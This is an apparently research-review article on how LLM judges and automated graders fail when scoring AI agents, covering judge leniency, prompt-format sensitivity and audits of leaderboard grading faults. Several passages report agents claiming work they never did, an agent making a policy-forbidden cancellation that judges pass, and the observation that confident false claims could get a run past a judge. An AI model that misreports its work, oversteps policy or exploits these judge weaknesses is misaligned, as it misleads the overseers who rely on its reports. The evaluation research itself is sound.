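The step-checking judge still missed most false statements in the reply. In 50 runs, Mohammadi left the procedure correct and added one of four invented sentences at the end, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order," when the record contained no subscription. The judge caught one of the four, an apology involving a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In one miss, it went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and declared the run clean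 with 92 percent confidence. In most of its misses the judge mentioned the reply, and in some it quoted the invented sentence and accepted it. An agent could probably end its runs with confident false claims of extra work and get them past this judge.

Even a judge that can inspect the result directly may defer to a confident statement. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge with tools that was checking whether an agent had completed a database migration. The judge counted rows, checked individual records and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success. But its input also contained a claim that an expert had verified a failure, so it deferred to the expert and marked the run as failed, with a confidence of 0.7. This single case shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

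### Changing the judge's instructions

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result than the evidence so far, which suggests that judges are easily thrown off. The benchmark freezes an agent's run at a point where the agent is likely to act on something invented, for instance by clicking a button that isn't on the page. OpenAI's o4-mini then grades the next action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. To test this judge, Zhang and colleagues made two altered versions of its prompt, shuffling its four parts (the task, the risk description, the scoring rubric and the agent's output) and changing the heading levels. On 160 examples, the verdict stayed the same in 87.5 percent of cases with one version and 77.5 percent with the other. For actions that the judge had originally graded as hallucinated, the figures were 95 and 85 percent.

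Zhang and colleagues call this "largely robust", and reruns of the original prompt support that description. When they reran it with more random sampling, 84.9 and 81.9 percent of verdicts matched the original run, so reordering the prompt changed about as many verdicts as random sampling did. The comparison is inexact because the reordered prompts may have run without the extra randomness. Agreement of 77.5 percent also means that 36 of the 160 verdicts changed because of headings and order.

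The disagreement with Dev and colleagues is smaller than the two conclusions suggest. After layout changes, their judges gave the expected verdict 78 percent of the time on FORTRESS, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues consider stable. The lower figures come from HarmBench and PERSUADE. There are also several differences in method:

- Zhang and colleagues rearranged the judge's own prompt and left the agent's output alone, while Dev and colleagues edited the answer under review. A judge could ignore heading levels in its instructions and still react to messy layout in an answer.
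- Zhang and colleagues compared the judge with its own earlier verdicts. Dev and colleagues compared it with an expected label, so ordinary grading errors lowered their figures.
- o4-mini chose among three grades, with a rubric written for each type of risk. The PERSUADE judges had six grades and a much vaguer quality to assess.

The number of grades a judge can choose from seems to matter. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". To isolate the effect of wording, it also repeated each instruction unchanged and subtracted the disagreement between repeats. Rewording reduced agreement somewhat on all four tasks. The loss was largest when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, roughly three times the loss on the next most affected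 task. It was still the largest when the study reduced the ratings to two levels, so the vagueness of "coherence" is probably also part of the reason.

Subtracting the noise can make an erratic judge look insensitive to wording, because a judge that already disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a judge running inside an agent harness looked less sensitive than the same model called directly for this reason. They report such cases but do not interpret them when the judge's agreement with itself is below 90 percent. Under a similar rule, the 37.5 percent on exact repeats would rule out concluding either that layout matters on PERSUADE or that it doesn't.

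Changes to the instructions can do far more damage when they change the meaning. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 570 students' answers to a computer vision exam worth 35 points. A three-sentence preamble told the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score, and never to give partial credit for work that doesn't run. The preamble pushed 14 of 17 open-weights models out of the usable range, to an average error of 8 points or more, and three of them gave almost every student zero. By comparison, two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. The leading closed models' grades shifted, but the models stayed in the usable range. On a second exam, the preamble made ten of the open models less accurate and seven more accurate, because most of them had been marking too generously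 without it.

Habibullah and colleagues traced the damage to the two sentences about withholding credit; the adjective "harsh" contributed little. Those sentences change what the judge has to do, so the experiment doesn't test form alone and doesn't contradict the *MIRAGE-Bench* result. Still, a developer who adds one stern sentence to a judge's prompt may substantially change how the judge grades.

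The way a judge has to report its verdict also causes errors. In two of the exam runs that Habibullah and colleagues examined closely, 20 and 43 percent of the papers scored zero had written explanations that listed partial credit. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 24 percent of one judge's verdicts were unreadable because its responses hit a length limit before reaching the verdict. A second judge had almost no such failures with the same setup.

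*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests that a model may form a judgment internally and that the requested answer format determines whether that judgment reaches the output. The experiment recorded a model's internal activity while the model gave a star rating, then inserted that activity into a run where the model had to answer with a label such as "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, this switched the answer to the positive label in at least 99 percent of pairs on three datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in only 4 percent of pairs on one of the same datasets, so the explanation may hold only for some models.

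### Artificial edits and real agents

An experiment of this kind can show that a feature affects a judge, but the effect on a benchmark score also depends on how often agents produce that feature. If odd indentation changes the judge's verdict on 10 percent of the answers that have it, and 5 percent of an agent's answers have it, the agent's score shifts by at most half a percentage point. The shift may be smaller, because changes from fail to pass offset changes from pass to fail. Dev and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report the share of verdicts that matched, which doesn't show how many of the others changed in each direction.

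Real agents also differ in many ways at once. One may write longer answers, cite more sources, use more headings and stop earlier than another. Changing one feature at a time doesn't show how a judge reacts to the combination. The white-space edits also don't change the features that matter most to answer extractors, such as tags, boxes and units.

Planted faults have a similar weakness, which Mohammadi tested directly by having a real model, in addition to the scripted agent, handle 60 support cases. A rule-based checker found that the agent had stopped too early in 13 of them. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these 13 failures, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven cases it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as if the matter were settled, a combination that the planting procedure never produced. Thirteen cases are few, and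 the same model served as both agent and judge, but the gap suggests that planted faults can be much easier to spot than natural ones.

The edits can also contain accidental clues. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* in which the correct candidate came first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" was indistinguishable from a perfect one. Another template reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look less consistent than it was. The rebuilt benchmark had new flaws of the same sort, and each one passed every check that wasn't designed to detect it.

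Fiedler's biology data showed that applying one set of error rates to two models is dangerous, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns of the same danger with agent trajectories. For the same reason, a developer can't safely use error rates from edited transcripts to correct a real agent's score.

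## Comparisons of graders with each other and with people

Other researchers avoid artificial edits by leaving finished runs unchanged and changing only the grader. Any difference in the scores then comes from the grading, but a person or another trusted check is needed to tell which grader is right.

### A strict program, a lenient model and a person

Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, compared ways of grading LAMBDA, an open-source agent that answers questions about data by writing and running code. They gave it 153 questions, each with a data file and a single number as the correct answer. One question asks for the probability that a randomly selected loan belongs to someone who has a mortgage or owns their home. The grading had three layers:

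1. A strict program extracts up to three numbers from the agent's output, takes the one closest to the key, and accepts it if it is within 2 percent.
2. If the strict program rejects the answer, GPT-4o-mini reads the agent's full output, works out which number the agent meant as its final answer, and allows a 3 percent difference. The lenient grade is a pass if either grader accepts the answer.
3. A person reads the full record of every run and applies the same 3 percent rule.

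The person judged 72 answers right and 81 wrong. In the table, recall (r in the score equation) is the share of right answers that a grader credits.

| Grader | Right answers credited (of 72) | Recall | Wrong answers credited (of 81) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, simple extractor | 19 | 26% | 0 | 12.4% |
| Strict, better extractor | 62 | 86% | 0 | 40.5% |
| Lenient | 70 | 97% | 0 | 45.8% |
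| Person | 72 | – | – | 47.1% |

No automated grader credited a wrong answer, so each had a precision (the share of credited answers that are right) of 100 percent. But the lenient grader credited only 70 answers, so its true precision could be as low as about 96 percent.

The 60-point rise in the strict grader's recall came entirely from a better extractor, which more than tripled the score with no change in the agent's work. The simple extractor takes the last number in the text, which is often wrong because LAMBDA tends to finish with numbered suggestions for next steps. The better extractor splits the output into blocks and takes its numbers from the block that shares the most words with the question or contains a phrase such as "the answer is".

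Even the better extractor failed in one run of the loan question. The agent computed 0.61, stated it clearly, and then printed the first five rows of a 55-column table. The extractor took a 2 from a block of code, where the agent had specified rounding to two decimal places. In another run, it extracted 0.61, and the strict program passed the answer. The lenient grader passed the answer in both runs.

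Zheng and Hsu also changed the protocol. When the harness could not find a clear number, it sent up to two follow-up messages asking for the number alone. These messages raised the share of runs with a gradable answer from 36 to 97 percent, and the lenient score from 16 to 46 percent. Zheng and Hsu conclude that the messages worked mainly as a reminder about format, because repeating the original question alongside them didn't help.

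This is only partly convincing. In 78 of the 94 runs that succeeded only after nudges, the lenient grader had found no answer in the earlier text. In one of the paper's examples, which asks for the rate of a Poisson distribution, the agent's first turn only loaded the file and asked which column to model. The nudges there seem to have prompted the calculation as well as the final number. Some of the 30-point gain therefore probably comes from extra work by the agent.

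The human grading has weaknesses too. A single annotator did it, and could see the automated grades during a first pass over excerpts of at most 100 characters. The annotator's judgments from the excerpts alone matched the final label in 136 of the 153 cases, whereas the lenient grader, a small model with the whole transcript, matched it in 151.

### Short answers and narrow questions

LLM judges do well when they compare a short string with a reference answer. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) had agents investigate simulated cyberattacks by querying security logs and then submit an answer such as an IP address. String matching rejected too many good answers, because some agents wrote "The final answer is" before the address and others gave a full email address when the reference answer was only the user name. The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge instead and checked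 163 of its results by hand. The agent had submitted an answer in 132 of these, 56 right and 76 wrong, and the reviewers agreed with every verdict.

Wu and colleagues attribute much of this accuracy to the single-string answers, and they expect some errors in a larger sample. The judge made no errors on the 76 wrong answers, but the true w could still be about 4 percent. The result also depends on what the reviewers counted as correct. If an agent gave two IP addresses and one was correct, they accepted the answer, because security experts had told them that narrowing the search to two addresses is useful. DeepSearchQA's rule would fail the same answer, so a reviewer applying it would have found mistakes in the judge's verdicts.

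Judges can also be accurate without a full answer key if the grading is split into small questions. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduced CaRR, a reward for training search agents that gives credit for supporting an answer with evidence. The judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, checks whether the agent's response names each person, place or thing that the question only describes. It then checks whether the cited web pages support each statement about them. In a manual review of ten trajectories, the judge was right on 125 of 128 names (97.7 percent) and 156 of 164 statements (95.1 percent).

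These figures look much better than REFLECT's, where the best judge caught only 52 percent of planted claims that the sources didn't support. But CaRR's judge was given a list of statements and the relevant web text, while REFLECT's judges had to find the problem in a whole run. CaRR's accuracy also includes statements that the pages did support, which may be easier to get right. The review covered only ten trajectories from one model, and it doesn't report whether the judge was more often too lenient or too strict.

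In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of agents that respond to security breaches, a human expert graded ten trajectories on each of 60 narrow checkpoints. On 98 percent of the checkpoints, the expert's score and the LLM judges' score differed by at most one point. But narrow questions don't guarantee agreement. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests phone agents, one judge disagreed with human annotators on 148 rubric criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. Another judge was too lenient on 188.

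### A polite cancellation

Grading becomes harder when the judge has no reference and must decide whether a whole job went well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this using the airline and retail customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. Two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1, each attempted 90 tasks three times under four settings, which ranged from no safeguards to three. This produced 2,160 episodes, and four graders scored all of them:

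- the benchmark's own state-based grader
- an LLM judge, gpt-4.1-mini, which reads the conversation and the log of tool calls
- the same judge with the company's policy document added
- a "boundary evaluator", a simple rule that checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened

In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy doesn't allow. The agent should refuse, but it calls the cancellation tool, the database records the change, and the conversation ends politely. The state-based grader fails the episode because the reservation should still exist, but the LLM judge passes it. The boundary evaluator labels it a "premature commitment", meaning a change the agent should not have made.

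When the judge graded the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with the state-based grader on only 56.2 percent of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the state-based grader failed, and it failed only 17 that the state-based grader passed. These counts imply a success rate of about 96 percent according to the judge and 53 percent according to the state-based grader. A rule that passed every episode would have agreed with the state-based grader 53 percent of the time, only about 3 percentage points less often than the judge did.

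To check whether the state-based grader was at fault, Im and a colleague labeled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 episodes, without seeing any grader's verdict or the answer key. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, the state-based grader agreed with their labels on 81.8 percent of episodes, the boundary evaluator on 76.6 percent, and the judge on 58.4 percent. When the state-based grader was wrong, it was more often too strict than too lenient.

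Im added stronger judges and repeated the judging on these 120 episodes with full transcripts, because the main experiment had truncated long ones. The table gives some of the results as r and w from the score equation. The last column covers 11 episodes in which human labelers confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change.

| Grader | Correct credited (r) | Wrong credited (w) | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) |
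| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-based | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 0.89 | 10 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with policy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0 |

With shortened transcripts, gpt-4.1-mini had passed all 11, with or without the policy. Its r and w are so close that a real improvement of one point would raise the score by only about 0.09 points.

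The boundary evaluator caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model. Im emphasizes this result, but it was guaranteed, because the group contains only episodes with an unexpected database change and the evaluator's rule flags every such episode. A fairer test is all 53 episodes in which, according to the human labels, the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. The state-based grader caught 40 of these, the boundary evaluator caught 24, and gpt-4.1-mini caught between 6 and 9. Most of the boundary evaluator's misses were episodes where the task required a change but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

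### Confident wording or missing evidence

The judge may have passed the cancellation because the conversation sounded successful, or because the judge lacked the facts needed to see the failure. In the first case, a developer can hide the agent's closing message or use a judge that gives it less weight. In the second, the developer needs to give the judge access to the database or the policy.

Im's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of politeness, because every judge read the agent's own words. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looks at wording more directly, using 9,876 public trajectories from the same benchmark. Advani calls a run a false success if the agent says it has finished the job but the database shows otherwise, as when an agent announces a refund it never issued. False successes made up 45 percent of failed airline runs and 47 percent of failed retail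 runs.

Advani used AUROC to measure how well five judge models separated false successes from real ones. AUROC here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No judge exceeded 0.65. Trajectories that contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" received completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the real outcome.

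This is good evidence that confident wording sways judges, but wording can't be the whole explanation. Advani deleted the agent's final message in one version of the test, and in another removed everything the agent had said, leaving only the customer's requests and the tools' output. The judges still didn't exceed 0.65. They didn't exceed it when given the full task specification either, so missing requirements can't fully explain the result. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the trajectories contained useful clues that the judges didn't use. Advani's test leaves out failures that the agent admitted, which are presumably easier to spot.

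Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and found almost no correlation (at most about 0.01) between a judge's choice and the difference in length. They did not test agent runs, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for long trajectories.

Im's policy experiment shows that extra information can help or hurt, depending on the judge. Adding the policy made almost no difference to gpt-4.1-mini. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but it also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failed, up from 11 without the policy. None of these judges could see the final database, so the study does not show how much that would have helped.

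*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can look for evidence themselves. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web search, file and database work, and office software. For file, database and office tasks, Shi and colleagues restored the environment to the state the agent had left it in, and the judge could inspect it with tools. For search tasks, the judge could browse the web. One agent gave 9 August 2025 as the release date of a technical report. A judge without tools replied that it could not confirm the date, while a judge with a browser opened the report's page and found the date 19 September there.

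Tools raised the F1 score of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. The biggest gain was on presentation slides, where gpt-5-mini went from 45.1 to 76.3. Allowing more rounds of tool use also helped, but more reasoning did not reliably help. With tools, gpt-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Lack of evidence therefore seems to have limited these judges more than lack of reasoning did.

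Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, ahead of gpt-5-mini with them, so the results of Shi and colleagues don't quite support their claim that their judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them. The absolute scores are also modest. If about half the trajectories were successful, as the selection method suggests, a judge that passed everything would have an F1 of about 67. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 61.0 and GPT-5.1 scored 53.5, so they probably rejected many good runs because they could not verify them. A judge without enough evidence can also err in the other direction, as Im's did by passing almost everything.

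A judge can also notice a problem that the scoring system then fails to report. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent that their own company had deployed. In 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automated release check flagged none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms an order, and the judge scored 113 of those under "brand voice". The rubric's only categories were brand voice, intent and personalization. The release check didn't use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so a better judge would not have changed its results.

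### Eleven judges on the same runs

Browser Use, a company that makes software for web agents, compared 11 judges on its own benchmark. *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, by Browser Use co-founder Zunic, reports the results for 104 finished runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The strictest judge passed 62.5 percent of the runs and the most lenient passed 83.7 percent. Zunic notes that this 21-point spread is wider than the gap between most models people compare. The judges unanimously passed 48 runs and unanimously failed 9, but disagreed on the other 47, or 45 percent.

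In one of the disputed tasks, the agent had to open a recommended "space" on a website, find one of its top contributors, and report how many followers that person had. The page of recommendations required a login, so the agent used a public space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed the run and six failed it. They had the same screenshots but disagreed about whether the task allowed a substitute space, so better evidence would not have settled the disagreement.

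Other disputes can come from how the harness prepares the evidence. Long runs contain too many screenshots and too much page text for a single prompt, so the harness has to leave some out. If it omits the page that supports an answer, the judge can't tell that answer from an invented one. Zunic reports that judges then began to call correct answers hallucinations. The company now uses an agent as its judge, so the judge can open the files and go back through the record.

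Browser Use also replaced pass-or-fail grading with a score from 0 to 100. Four gradings of the same runs differed only in a setting that should not matter, yet the pass rate varied by 20 points, while the average score varied by only half a point. Pass-or-fail grading exaggerates small changes because a run that moves from 49 to 51 goes from no credit to full credit. The company had human labels for all 104 runs, but Zunic doesn't report how often each judge agreed with them, so readers can't tell from the comparison which judge is best.

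### Consistency and validity

A grader is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it grades the same run, and valid if its verdict reflects whether the agent did the task. A judge that passes every run is perfectly consistent but useless. Consistency is much easier to measure because it requires no human labels or database, which makes it tempting to report as evidence of quality.

Browser Use makes its scores steadier by running three judges and taking the median, but Zunic describes the result as "consistent, not correct". Sometimes one judge finds a buried error, such as a price filter that the agent set to $20,000 instead of $2,000, and gives the run 10 while the others give it about 96. The median is then about 96, even though the judge that gave 10 was right. The company tried sending such cases to a fourth model, but this made the final score less stable, so it went back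 to the median and accepted that it would miss some real errors.

Some judges are consistently biased, so running them again would reproduce the bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, yet both strongly favored one answer in a pair because of its position. With the order balanced, an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time, but Qwen was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini by 12.5.

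Agreement between judges doesn't show that their verdicts are right if they all answer the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents whose judge penalized any mention of a false claim, even when an agent was only reporting what a teammate had said. Three new judges graded 10,992 items and agreed well with one another. Their verdicts largely matched the original ones when they counted every mention, but matched much less when they counted only claims the agent itself had asserted. Adding more judges under the original rule would have made the mistake look better supported without correcting it.

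Raw agreement can be misleading even when the comparison is with people, because two graders that both pass most runs will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Im's study, the judge and the state-based grader would agree on about 53 percent of episodes by chance alone, so their observed agreement of 56.2 percent gives a kappa of only about 0.07. The judge's 98.2 percent agreement with itself is also less remarkable than it looks, because the judge passes nearly everything and two unrelated sets of its verdicts would match about 90 percent of the time.

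*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, reports an example of the same problem. One of its judges checks whether the simulated user behaved properly, and it agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 trajectories. The annotator had passed 90 of them, so a judge that passed every trajectory would have agreed on 90. The kappa was 0.142, and the judge missed six of the ten trajectories that the annotator failed.

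The benchmark's judge of the agents themselves was much better, and most of its errors were on the strict side. It passed only 2 of the 56 trajectories that most human annotators failed, but it failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. The benchmark's developers chose this judge because they preferred to underestimate success. That choice is reasonable if a pass has to be trustworthy, but comparing agents fairly still requires a judge that is equally strict with all of them.

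Human labels can also be unreliable. In Im's study, two annotators judged whether the agent had followed company policy, and at first they agreed on only 65 percent of episodes. After they discussed the criteria, narrowed the question to whether the final outcome complied, and labeled the episodes again, agreement rose to 74 percent, but kappa was only 0.31. They settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting. None of the four graders did better against the resulting labels than a rule that always answered "compliant." The labels may be too uncertain to rank the graders on this question, and Im does not rank them.

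## Audits of published agent scores

A leaderboard can be wrong even when its grader is accurate, because other code controls when the grader starts, how its verdict is read, and what is recorded if there is no verdict. Faults in this code are hard to notice because the scores still look plausible. Auditors look for them by recomputing published scores from saved runs.

### Runs that never reached the grader

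In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two public leaderboards without running any agents. They were the τ²-bench leaderboard and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose maintainers run many models on shared benchmarks and publish the logs.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two harnesses, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and HAL's own general-purpose agent, the Generalist. Liu looked at the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. On these, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent gives up some accuracy for its flexibility.

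The gap came from how the conversations ended. τ-bench computes a reward only when an episode ends, which happens when the agent calls a terminating tool (such as the one that transfers the customer to a human) or when the simulated customer answers a message with a stop signal. The Generalist runs its own loop of tool calls, sends the customer one closing message, and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't answer that message with the stop signal. In those cases the episode never ends, so the grader doesn't check the database and HAL stores a reward of zero.

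If a customer asks to move a flight to Tuesday, the Generalist could change the booking correctly, write "Your flight is now on Tuesday" and still score zero, the same as an agent that did nothing useful. The grader ran on 98 percent of Tool-Calling episodes but only 51 percent of Generalist ones. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, so they had not hit a step limit.

Liu graded the missing episodes by replaying the agent's actions in a copy of the environment and applying τ-bench's rule to the result. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the two agents, which had been 13 points apart, tied.

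If the new grades are correct, r in the score equation was about 0.30/0.43, or 0.70, well above the 51 percent of episodes that the grader read. If the grader also read 51 percent of the episodes on these 41 tasks, about 59 percent of the graded episodes succeeded, compared with about 27 percent of the ungraded ones. Assuming that the ungraded episodes succeeded as often as the graded ones would have put the Generalist's accuracy at 0.59, which is further from 0.43 than the published figure was.

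### What the new passes consist of

Most of the correction comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. On these tasks, τ-bench passes an agent that leaves the database unchanged, provided its messages contain any required strings, so an agent could pass some of them without looking anything up. This leniency applied equally to the graded episodes of both harnesses, so extending it to the remaining episodes was fair. However, many of the new passes are weak evidence that the agent did the job.

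On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but the evidence is much stronger because the agent's own tool calls include the required change in all 23 ungraded episodes that passed. Based on the per-model figures, the full correction added about 77 passes in 613 episodes, so these 23 account for roughly 30 percent of it.

The correction was also uneven across models:

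| Model | Tool-Calling (%) | Generalist, published (%) | Generalist, all graded (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 52 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 34 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 41 | 18 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 17 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 32 |

With the Generalist harness, GPT-4.1 originally scored slightly above o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but after the correction it scored at least ten points below both. The missing grades therefore affected comparisons between models within one harness as well as between harnesses. Each model has only 40 to 82 Generalist episodes, so differences of a few points could be chance.

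Although the two harnesses tie when results are pooled across models, the Generalist still trails Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, and leads by 11 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The harnesses also differ in other ways, including their step limits and where the agent finds the airline's policy, which is in the system prompt for Tool-Calling and in a file that the Generalist has to open. The corrected scores remove the evidence for a large general penalty, but they don't show that the two harnesses are equally good with any particular model.

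### Records that mix the agent and the grader

Another fault let Liu tell which episodes had been graded. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database by replaying the reference actions in the same environment that recorded the agent's actions. The environment records both sets of actions in one list, which HAL saved as the agent's actions. A copy of the reference actions in a record therefore shows that the grader ran.

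The grader's actions appear in 68 percent of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent made no tool calls, yet the record contains the complete correct sequence. An LLM judge reading one of these records would see an almost perfect run. These records would also be poor training data, because a model trained on them would partly learn from the grader's actions.

The two kinds of action are hard to separate. They usually come at the end of the record, but when a Generalist episode ended with a transfer to a human, HAL's harness added its closing message after the grader had finished. Liu first checked only the end of the record, which missed 73 graded Generalist episodes, and later posted a correction. As a check on the final method, rerunning the grader at each recorded ending reproduced the stored reward in all 1,951 graded records.

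HAL's cost figures had a similar fault. Its software logged some model calls twice, once in a wrapper and once in the underlying client, and added both to the total. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 listed exactly double the real cost, while 46 listed the right amount. One run appeared on the leaderboard at $149.98 instead of $74.99. HAL plots accuracy against cost, so the uneven doubling could make one agent look like worse value than another when it wasn't.

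### Grading old runs with new code

Benchmark maintainers often correct their graders, which leaves old and new entries scored by different rules. τ²-bench has a command that regrades saved runs with newer code. Liu ran it with four versions of the grader and found three kinds of change.

The maintainers of the banking tasks handled a grading error well. They fixed the grader, warned that old and new scores were not comparable, and published tables of results from before and after the fix. No pass became a failure in the runs Liu checked. But the fix reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 leaderboard entries, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The rankings changed because the old grader had rejected good runs from some agents more often than from others.

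An earlier release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the changes but contained no warning that scores from before and after them might not be comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older runs, 77 verdicts changed, some in each direction. Score changes ranged from −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

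The telecom tasks produced the largest error. In these tasks, the customer has tools too, and some runs use a "solo" mode with no simulated customer. The regrading command identified solo runs by checking for one agent name. Four saved files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message and made none of its intended changes. The command printed a warning for each call but still produced a score. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A file from the agent with the expected name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops.

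Someone who saw only the 0.17, and didn't know the score had fallen from 0.99, would probably conclude that the agent was weak.

### The maintainers' response

Liu reported the HAL faults on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. By then the leaderboard had notes, dated 5 October, that describe the Generalist's airline scores as a lower bound that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The notes also warn about the doubled costs and tell users to remove the grader's actions from the records.

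The maintainers responded quickly and openly, but by 3 November they had not changed the archived records or recalculated the costs. The warnings also don't reach people who downloaded the data earlier or copied a score into a paper. The τ-bench and τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was still waiting for approval.

### A capital letter, a decimal place and a file path

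Sometimes the grader reaches the right verdict, but another program can't read it. *HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to make agent harnesses use fewer tokens. In one test, an agent scored 3.13 percent, or one success, on 32 training scenarios from GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks. The LLM judge had been writing "True", but the code that passed on its reply changed this to lowercase, and the benchmark's checker accepted only the capitalized form. All ten positive replies that the researchers examined had failed in this way.

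After the repair, the same harness succeeded on 13 of the 32 scenarios, or 40.62 percent. The capital letter may not account for the full 37-point difference, because Jiang and colleagues discarded the old verdicts and ran the agent again instead of regrading its old runs. They also changed a time limit and the rule for continuing a conversation. The agent used about 892,000 tokens per scenario in the new runs, up from 638,000, so it was doing more work in addition to having its verdicts accepted.

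Graders can also be too exact about numbers. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The HAL team reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42 to 95 percent. Switching from the team's standard harness to Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score to 78 percent. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one impossible task raised it to 95 percent.

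Some of the grading problems came from how the team set the range of acceptable answers. To be lenient, the team had run each task three times by hand and based the range on the spread of the results. This works when results vary slightly between runs, but when all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. The grader also rejected reasonable interpretations of other tasks whose instructions were vague.

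These errors had attracted little attention when the best agents scored about 20 percent, because an agent that can't get the code to run fails however strictly the grader treats the last decimal place. As agents improve, more of them get far enough for strictness to matter, and the same badly graded tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures. By the end, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code was failing only two tasks.

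The new harness added 36 points, more than the 17 from better grading. That gain may include some formatting effects, but the team doesn't know what caused it, and the harness's effect varied between models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the standard harness scored almost 10 points higher than Claude Code. The team also reports a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, so it isn't clear how large the gap would be if both runs had the corrected grading.

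Missing instructions can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If the instructions for a task don't specify where to save a script, but the tests check only one location, a working script saved elsewhere fails. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails all of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. This rule would catch an unstated file path, but it would have missed HAL's problem because the Generalist got credit in some episodes.

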